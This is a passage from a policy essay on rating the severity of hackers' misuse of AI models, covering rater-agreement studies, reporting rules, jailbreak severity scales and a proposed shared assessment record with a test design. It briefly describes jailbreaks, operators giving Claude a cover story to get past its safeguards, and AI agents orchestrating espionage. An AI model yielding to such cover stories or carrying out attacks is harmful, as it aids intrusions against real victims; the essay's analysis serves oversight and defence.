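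The study probably makes CVSS look worse than it is. Wunder and colleagues chose the three questions because experienced users had called them troublesome. Two of the problems, the revealing server and the missing protection, aren't flaws in the usual sense, and some participants thought CVSS shouldn't cover them. Most participants still found the system useful, even though they knew scores differed from person to person.

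### What raises agreement and what lowers it

Raters agree more when a question has an observable answer. The two versions of the website flaw differ mainly in how obvious the victim's action is, and raters agreed much less when the victim only visited the site than when the victim clicked something. In a threat report, "the model ran commands on the victim's network" is similarly observable, because an investigator can find the commands in a log. If the report says "the model played a central role", each reader has to decide what counts as central.

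Worked reference cases should also help, if people use them. In the CVSS study, participants who knew how the official documents treat seven tricky points scored the flaws more accurately, as did those who used the documents in their assessments. This doesn't prove that the documents improved accuracy, because careful people may be more likely both to read them and to score well. About 30% of participants had never read them. The guidance is spread over three documents, and 77% of participants used an online calculator that displays only brief explanations. Wunder and colleagues suggest putting fuller guidance in the calculator, where evaluators would see it as they score.

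The evidence that training helps is fairly weak. All of Marcoci and colleagues' raters had the same training, so we can't tell how much it helped, and individually they still did poorly. In the CVSS study, neither years of experience with CVSS nor the official training course made a difference to accuracy, though so few participants had taken the course that the study could easily have missed a benefit. An earlier CVSS experiment by Allodi and colleagues suggests that knowledge of the subject helps. Security professionals and students of information security scored flaws more accurately than students of general computer science, although scores within both of the better groups still varied widely.

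Pooling raters' scores has the best support. But as with probabilities, an average can hide disagreement, and the one investigator who rates an operation as critical may have noticed something the others missed.

Raters agree less when they have to infer something they can't observe directly. None of these experiments tested judgments of an operator's intent, but the officers in Baker and Mace's study made a partly comparable judgment. They could judge a source largely by its past record, but they had to judge whether new information was true by weighing it against everything else they knew. They departed from the school's answer far more often when judging the information than when judging the source. An AI company's investigator makes a similar inference when deciding whether someone asking for password-stealing code is a criminal or a security tester.

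Potential harm is also hard to rate. In the CVSS study, participants left 67 comments complaining that they lacked the context to judge a flaw's impact on data and systems, compared with 20 such comments in total on the three questions the researchers focused on. The severity of a database flaw depends on whether the database holds medical records or public information, for example, and a flaw's description rarely includes that detail. Wunder and colleagues did not test agreement on the impact questions, but because of this missing context, those questions might have produced even more disagreement than the ones they did test. An AI company that sees only its own logs often lacks similar context when it estimates what hackers could do with a tool.

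Raters also struggle when one question covers several things. Marcoci and colleagues' raters complained that some standards measured several qualities, and that a report could be strong in one and weak in another. They didn't know how much each standard counted towards the total, so some may have applied their own weights. The four grades also caused difficulty, and one rater wanted an option between "fair" and "good".

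A single total can lead raters to distort the answers that produce it. One CVSS user falsely claimed that an attacker would need physical access to the machine, purely to lower a problem's score. The low score may have been sensible, but the false answer would have misled anyone who later used it to plan a defence. Another participant liked CVSS's questions but disliked the scoring.

ARiES requires raters to make several of the judgments that cause disagreement, including judgments about an actor's intent and the potential harm. Raters should rarely disagree about whether the actor used a chat window or Claude Code, because that is recorded. Suppose two investigators agree on everything except potential harm, and one gives the impact part 8 points out of 30 while the other gives it 26. Their total scores for the same account could then be 50 and 68. Anthropic's paper on the score doesn't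 report how often such differences occur.

Anthropic has Claude grade technical sophistication, so one model can grade every account and the grades don't depend on how strict or lenient each investigator is. But a newer version of the model might be stricter or more lenient than the old one. When the CVSS users changed their minds, the changes went both ways and nearly cancelled out. A change of model could move every grade in the same direction, and readers might mistake the shift for a trend among hackers.

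## A common assessment record and how to test it

Companies that publish threat reports have no common set of questions about misuse. People who score software flaws with CVSS often disagree, but they all answer the same eight questions. Several governments and industry groups collect information about AI incidents, or plan to, but none of the main schemes in place or proposed in early December 2026 would let a reader compare the severity of two companies' cases.

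### Reporting rules and proposals in late 2026

The companies already have a private channel for sharing information, the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists them as flaws in models, threats to models, and dangerous capabilities. The flaws include *jailbreaks*, ways of getting a model past its safeguards. "Threats" means attempts to break into models or manipulate them, so the agreement clearly covers stealing a model but may not cover a spy using one to polish a phishing email.

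By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, among other things, and planned to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, according to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. In April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company Alphabet announced that they would also use the Forum to share information about Chinese industrial espionage against them (FDD, *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft*, 2026). The published categories don't include a severity scale.

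The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates voluntary sharing, which is continuous and runs in several directions, from incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority after a defined event. It explains that if the definition of a reportable event is vague, each company will interpret it differently, "undermining comparability". Companies will also interpret "incremental" and "escalation" differently if those terms are loosely defined.

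California's SB 53 requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says the report must give the date, the nature of the incident and whether it involved the use of a frontier model. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* says the deadline is 24 hours when danger is imminent, and lists four kinds of incident: unauthorised tampering, a catastrophic risk that becomes real, loss of control, and deliberate evasion of safeguards. The last kind concerns models that deceive their developers, so it doesn't cover hackers who deceive a model. A California State Assembly analysis defines a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Nothing Anthropic has published about GTG-1002, the best-known case of AI-run espionage, comes near that threshold, so the case probably wouldn't have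 been reportable on that ground. The reports are also not public, although *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* says the state will send its governor and legislature an anonymised summary each year.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, sets different reporting deadlines for different harms. Signatories must send a first report within two days if their model was involved in serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. These deadlines can't serve as a severity scale. Companies have longer to report a death than a power cut, presumably because the authorities can still do something about the latter.

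The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published a voluntary reporting framework with 29 criteria in February 2025. It separates harm that has happened (an "incident") from harm that might happen (a "hazard"), a distinction that is often blurred in threat reports. But the framework has to cover self-driving cars and biased hiring software as well as hacking, and none of its criteria cover what a hacker could have done with another model.

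In December 2026 Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Both deadlines implement the voluntary White House accord of September. Because the standards are still pending, it isn't yet clear whether the auditors will check anything in a threat report.

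The most detailed work on a shared severity scale concerns jailbreaks. Anthropic has published an early draft of a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to write, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own CVSS-style rating in November 2026.

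Anthropic's draft scores a jailbreak on four factors: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker can find it. The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools, the scoring stops at 0. Analysts may raise the final level but can't lower it.

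This scale has a stated baseline, unlike ARiES. Anthropic illustrates the baseline with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been severe because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score 0 today, even if the model did the same thing, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

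But a jailbreak is separate from the operation that uses it. Anthropic could score the cover story that GTG-1002's operators gave Claude without knowing whether they broke into anything.

Anthropic's talks with MITRE, which Guru and colleagues announced in June 2026, could produce standard labels for what AI agents do in an attack. Two other proposed initiatives might host common ratings. In August, an alliance linked to Nvidia announced a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies also plan a standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027. It would reportedly be modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that regulates American brokers (Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI,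 Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

### Two national scales for harm

Governments already rate the harm from cyberattacks. The US government introduced its Cyber Incident Severity Schema in 2016, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre adopted its current categories in 2018. Both have six levels, but a higher number means a worse incident in the American system and a milder one in the British system.

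| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 5: imminent threat to wide-scale critical services, the government's stability or lives | 1: sustained disruption of essential services or harm to national security, with severe social or economic consequences or deaths |
| | 4: likely to have a significant impact on public safety, security, the economy, foreign relations or civil liberties | 2: serious impact on central government, essential services, much of the population or the economy |
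| | 3: likely to have a demonstrable impact on any of these or on public confidence | 3: serious impact on a large organisation or local government, or considerable risk to central government or essential services |
| | 2: may have such an impact | 4: serious impact on a medium-sized organisation, or considerable risk to a large one or local government |
| | 1: unlikely to have such an impact | 5: serious impact on a small organisation, considerable risk to a medium-sized one, or early signs of an attack on a large one or government |
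| Least | 0: unsubstantiated or inconsequential | 6: attack on an individual, or early signs of one on a small or medium-sized organisation |

The American levels mix likelihood with severity. Levels 1 to 3 differ mainly in how probable an impact is, while levels 3 and 4 differ mainly in how large it is. An analyst who estimates a 30% chance of a disastrous attack on a power grid could defend level 2 because an impact "may" happen, or level 4 because the impact would be significant.

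The British categories are easier to apply, because anyone can tell whether the victim was a ministry or a small shop. But they combine actual and potential harm. Category 3 covers both an attack that crippled a supermarket chain and a risk to a ministry that never materialised.

Neither scale helps much in rating an attack on many victims at once. Anthropic describes criminals who broke into one software provider and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. Under the British categories, an analyst could reach quite different ratings by considering the provider alone or by treating the harm to all the customers together as serious harm to the economy.

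The American schema does have one feature that would suit AI companies, a label for how far the attackers got. It is recorded alongside the levels and can be preparation, contact with the target, presence inside the target's systems, or an effect such as destroyed data. An AI company often sees only the preparation, and it could use this label to report that without guessing at the harm.

### The record

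The following record, which no company or standards body uses, takes the size of the victim from the British scale and the stage of the attack from the American one. It also adds the items whose absence has made threat reports hard to compare.

| Field | What the company enters |
|---|---|
| AI's role | Advice, tool building, execution or orchestration at each stage, and which decisions people made |
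| Uplift over no AI | Less than twofold, two- to tenfold, more than tenfold, or something the actor could not otherwise have done |
| Uplift over a free model | The same choices, compared with the best open-weight model of that date, by name |
| Observed harm | A level from 0 to 5 for the worst-hit victim, the number of victims, and how far the attackers got |
| Potential harm | The highest level that had at least a 20% chance of happening within a year if nobody had stopped the operation |
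| Likelihood | A percentage range for each judgment that the company could not observe directly |
| Analytic confidence | High, moderate or low for each of those judgments, with the reason |
| Not visible | What the company could not see |
| Selection | How many operations the company found in the period, and why it published this one |

Harm is rated from 0 to 5, where 0 means no known harm. Level 1 is a serious effect on an individual or small organisation, level 2 on a medium-sized organisation, level 3 on a large organisation or local government, and level 4 on central government or an essential service. Level 5 means deaths or the sustained loss of an essential service. Theft of confidential data counts as a serious effect, since otherwise most successful espionage would score 0. For influence operations, a Breakout Scale category could replace the harm level, recorded alongside the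 audience size.

The record includes two baselines because each is used to answer a different question. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of baseline an open question that may benefit from common practice across the industry. Companies can start naming the baselines they use before they settle that question.

The 20% in the potential harm field is arbitrary, but without some figure, an optimist will rate what was likely to happen next and a pessimist the worst thing imaginable. Every field also needs a "not assessed" option that is separate from zero.

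That option is one reason to publish a profile of ratings instead of a total. Suppose four fields each run from 0 to 4, and a company rates a case 3 on two and can't assess the others. The total is 6 if the blanks count as zero, but it could be as high as 14 if the company could assess all four. Publishing a 6 would make the case look mild because the company knew little about it. Totals would also tend to be higher for companies that investigate more thoroughly.

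ARiES adds its parts so that a gap in one doesn't wipe out the whole score. A profile handles gaps better because the reader can see which part is missing. A total also requires someone to decide how much weight to give harm relative to uplift. An official protecting a ministry and an engineer improving a model's safeguards would reasonably choose different weights, and a profile lets each apply their own.

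A total is still useful inside a company. Someone with 300 suspicious accounts to review has to decide what order to review them in, and a rough score is enough for that.

### The two verdicts in the record

The next table shows the public evidence on the cases behind "incremental efficiency" and "a fundamental shift". "Blank" means the company's public account doesn't include an answer.

| Field | UTA0388 (OpenAI) | GTG-1002 (Anthropic) |
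|---|---|---|
| AI's role | Advice and tool building | Execution and orchestration; people chose targets and approved the main steps |
| Uplift over no AI | Blank: faster code and fewer language errors, but no figures | About ten people's work under one operator (a preliminary estimate) |
| Uplift over a free model | Blank: compared with public techniques, not with a named model | Blank |
| Observed harm | Blank: no victims named | About 30 targets, a handful of break-ins, some at government and critical infrastructure organisations; what the thefts cost them is blank |
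| Potential harm | Blank | Blank: the ARiES score of 100 includes potential harm but doesn't describe it |
| Likelihood | The operators "appear to have" sought efficiency; no range | "We believe" it was the first case of its kind; no range |
| Analytic confidence | Blank | High for who was responsible; otherwise blank |
| Not visible | What the operators did outside ChatGPT, including whether they automated mass phishing | What other teams did with the access they received |
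| Selection | Blank | Notable and novel; number of operations found is blank |

OpenAI's account gives enough information to complete only two of the nine fields, the model's role and what the company couldn't see. Anthropic's account covers more of the fields, partly because an agent's logs contain more information and partly because critics and members of Congress asked for details over the following months.

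With the evidence laid out this way, the two verdicts hardly conflict, because OpenAI's is about uplift and Anthropic's is mostly about the role of AI.

Readers probably want to know whether Claude helped its hackers more than ChatGPT helped the others, but the table gives little basis for an answer because neither company tested a free model on the same work. DeepSeek might have written the phishing emails about as well as ChatGPT did. It might have failed at most of what Claude did, or done it in twice the time, and those two outcomes would put GTG-1002 in very different rows of the uplift scale. Either company could still run this test by giving the old tasks to a free model that was available in September 2025.

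The record can't settle one remaining disagreement, because "a fundamental shift" was also a claim about where hacking was going. That claim belongs in a separate, dated forecast.

The companies' analysts might also have disagreed about the evidence itself. OpenAI's analysts might have looked at GTG-1002's low success rate and ordinary hacking tools and called it a more efficient version of something familiar. Nobody knows, because no one has published a test in which analysts from both companies rated the same file.

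### Testing the record

Such a test would need four raters each from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and four from outside those companies, perhaps incident responders and academics. A neutral organisation, such as a university laboratory, would collect 15 case files from each company and rewrite them in one format. It would replace each victim's name with a description such as "a large manufacturer" or "a local council", replace each model's name with "the model", and remove the company's own verdict and adjectives such as "unprecedented".

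About half of the 60 files should be a random sample of everything a company investigated. If all of them were notable cases, the raters would never have to recognise an unremarkable one. The rest should be chosen to supply enough serious cases, since kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all the cases are alike.

Each rater would fill in the record alone, then choose between "incremental" and "escalation" for the whole case. These existing terms are worth including because, if the raters agree on the fields but disagree on the term, the problem is the companies' vocabulary, and better evidence won't fix it.

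After rating each file, the raters would also guess which company it came from. Blinding will sometimes fail, because investigators read each other's reports and Claude Code leaves different logs from a chat window. If most of the guesses are right, the organisers should not treat the ratings as blind. They should also exclude well-known cases such as GTG-1002.

Sixty files may seem a lot, but a smaller test would show very little. Suppose two raters agree on 75% of the cases when chance would produce 50%, so that kappa is 0.50. An approximate formula for the standard error of kappa is

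SE = √[observed × (1 − observed) / (N × (1 − chance)²)]

where N is the number of cases. The 95% range is about two standard errors on either side.

| Case files | Plausible range for kappa |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.12 to 0.88 |
| 60 | 0.28 to 0.72 |
| 200 | 0.38 to 0.62 |

With 20 files, the organisers couldn't tell near-useless ratings from excellent ones. Extra raters help somewhat, but they can't make up for having too few cases.

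The organisers should measure agreement on each field separately, using weighted kappa for the ordered fields, and compare agreement within each company to agreement between companies. If Anthropic's four raters agree with one another and so do OpenAI's four, but the two groups differ, each company has its own standard, and joint training might bring the standards closer. If raters at the same company can't agree, the question is probably badly written.

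Assessors should agree on the role of AI, since the logs usually show it. They will probably disagree about uplift over a free model until someone runs the free model, and they may never agree well on potential harm. The organisers could decide in advance that a field must reach a kappa of, say, 0.6 before companies publish it as a rating. A field that falls short would stay in the record as a written description.

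The next step would test the effect of training. Two raters from each group would spend half a day on worked examples, and the other two would get only the written guide. Everyone would then rate 60 new files, mixed with ten they had rated before to check whether they still give the same ratings. Both halves may improve with practice, so the effect of training should be measured by how much more the trained half improves.

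In a final round, the organisers would leave the companies' names on a new set of files. Suppose OpenAI's raters gave OpenAI's cases an average harm level of 2.0 in the blind rounds, as the other raters did, but gave comparable cases 1.5 once they knew the source, while the other raters stayed at 2.0. The half-level drop would directly measure loyalty to their employer, or caution about embarrassing it.

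Because all the raters would read the same file, even a perfect result would show only that they interpret evidence alike, not that the evidence is complete. For a few cases, the organisers could give half the raters the AI company's logs and the other half those logs plus a security firm's findings from the victim's network. The hotel Wi-Fi campaign that Anthropic and Microsoft both investigated would have been ideal for this if the companies had not already published the case.

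### Objections

Companies will worry about confidentiality. A detailed record could show hackers how a company caught them, and a redacted victim may still be recognisable if only one large semiconductor firm was attacked that month. Most of the record is coarse enough to avoid these problems, and a company can delay publication until an investigation ends. The case files for the test are more sensitive. The Frontier Model Forum already runs a confidential exchange and limits what recipients may do with the material, but the agreement would probably have to cover ordinary misuse of models as well as attacks on them. Redaction also makes cases harder to rate, because a rater who doesn't know which ministry lost its email can't judge very well how much that matters.

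*Antitrust law* is a smaller obstacle than it may look. It mainly covers agreements between competitors on things like prices, output or customers, and a common way of describing hackers is none of these. The risk would grow if the companies also agreed on which customers to ban or when to release a model. They can lower it by sending their ratings to the neutral organisation instead of to each other, and by letting anyone use the record, including small companies and developers of open models. The Forum says its sharing arrangements ensure antitrust compliance, so its members have at least had lawyers look at a similar problem.

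Outsiders worry more about *gaming*. A company that wants to look harmless can pick a generous baseline, enter "not assessed" wherever an honest answer would look bad, or publish only mild cases. Severity is already disputed for jailbreaks. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that AI companies listen to outside researchers but contest how severe their findings are. Named baselines and the selection field make some of these tricks visible. To stop them, an outsider with access to the company's files would have to re-rate a random sample of its cases. The accord's auditors could do this if their terms allow it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports both common transparency frameworks and independent assessments, so OpenAI would find it awkward to refuse.

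Investigators would be much more tempted to underrate harm if a high rating had legal consequences. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will limit what they share if sharing exposes them to reporting duties. The Forum is the companies' own association, so its argument is self-interested, but it is also plausible. An investigator who knows that harm level 4 requires a call to the regulator within two days will be tempted to find reasons for level 3. Regulators can base their thresholds on facts, such as a death or a confirmed break-in at a power company, instead of on the ratings.

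Some analysts will dislike the numbers, as Kent's "poets" did. False precision is a danger with a score such as 46.8 out of 100, but it is a much weaker objection to a choice between "two- to tenfold" and "more than tenfold", especially when "not assessed" is also an option. An investigator who doesn't know enough to choose between those bands also doesn't know enough to write "incremental".

The categories will also *become outdated quickly*, and this may be the hardest objection to answer. Among Anthropic's published cases, AI-run attacks went from remarkable to common in less than a year. Guru and colleagues expect that techniques now typical of the riskiest actors will become ordinary. Once nearly every operation counts as orchestration, the role field will no longer distinguish most operations from one another, and someone will have to subdivide orchestration, perhaps by how long the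 agents ran or how many victims they handled at once. Uplift ratings will also gradually fall as the free models improve.

Software security has had this problem for years, and its severity scale, CVSS, is in its fourth version. The usual remedy is to put a date and a version number on every rating. AI companies could also keep about 20 old cases as anchors and re-rate them whenever the questions change. If the anchors move up by half a level under the new version, readers can subtract half a level from any apparent change between versions. Re-rating the same cases with a new Claude model would also show whether it grades hackers more strictly than the last one.

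The record will sometimes be wrong because it was written early. The Forum points out that short deadlines produce premature and unreliable reports when they require a full analysis that nobody has had time to do. The first version can be mostly blank, as long as the company fills it in later and leaves the earlier version up.

Finally, there is a case against making the companies agree at all. Independent judgment is valuable because different people notice different things, and averaging their estimates works only if they haven't copied one another. If OpenAI and Anthropic had negotiated a joint verdict in autumn 2025, they might have settled on something like "a notable evolution", which would have told readers less than either company's own assessment. A shared committee could also lead all the companies to make the same mistake, and a dissenting investigator would find it harder to object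 to an industry position than to a colleague.

This is a good argument against requiring companies to reach the same verdict, but the record only requires them to answer the same questions. ODNI's standards already combine a shared vocabulary with a duty to report disagreement. Two AI companies could do the same by rating the same case separately, before discussing it, and publishing both profiles. If one then estimated the uplift over a named free model at less than twofold and the other at more than tenfold, a third party could give the free model the task from the case and see how long it took.
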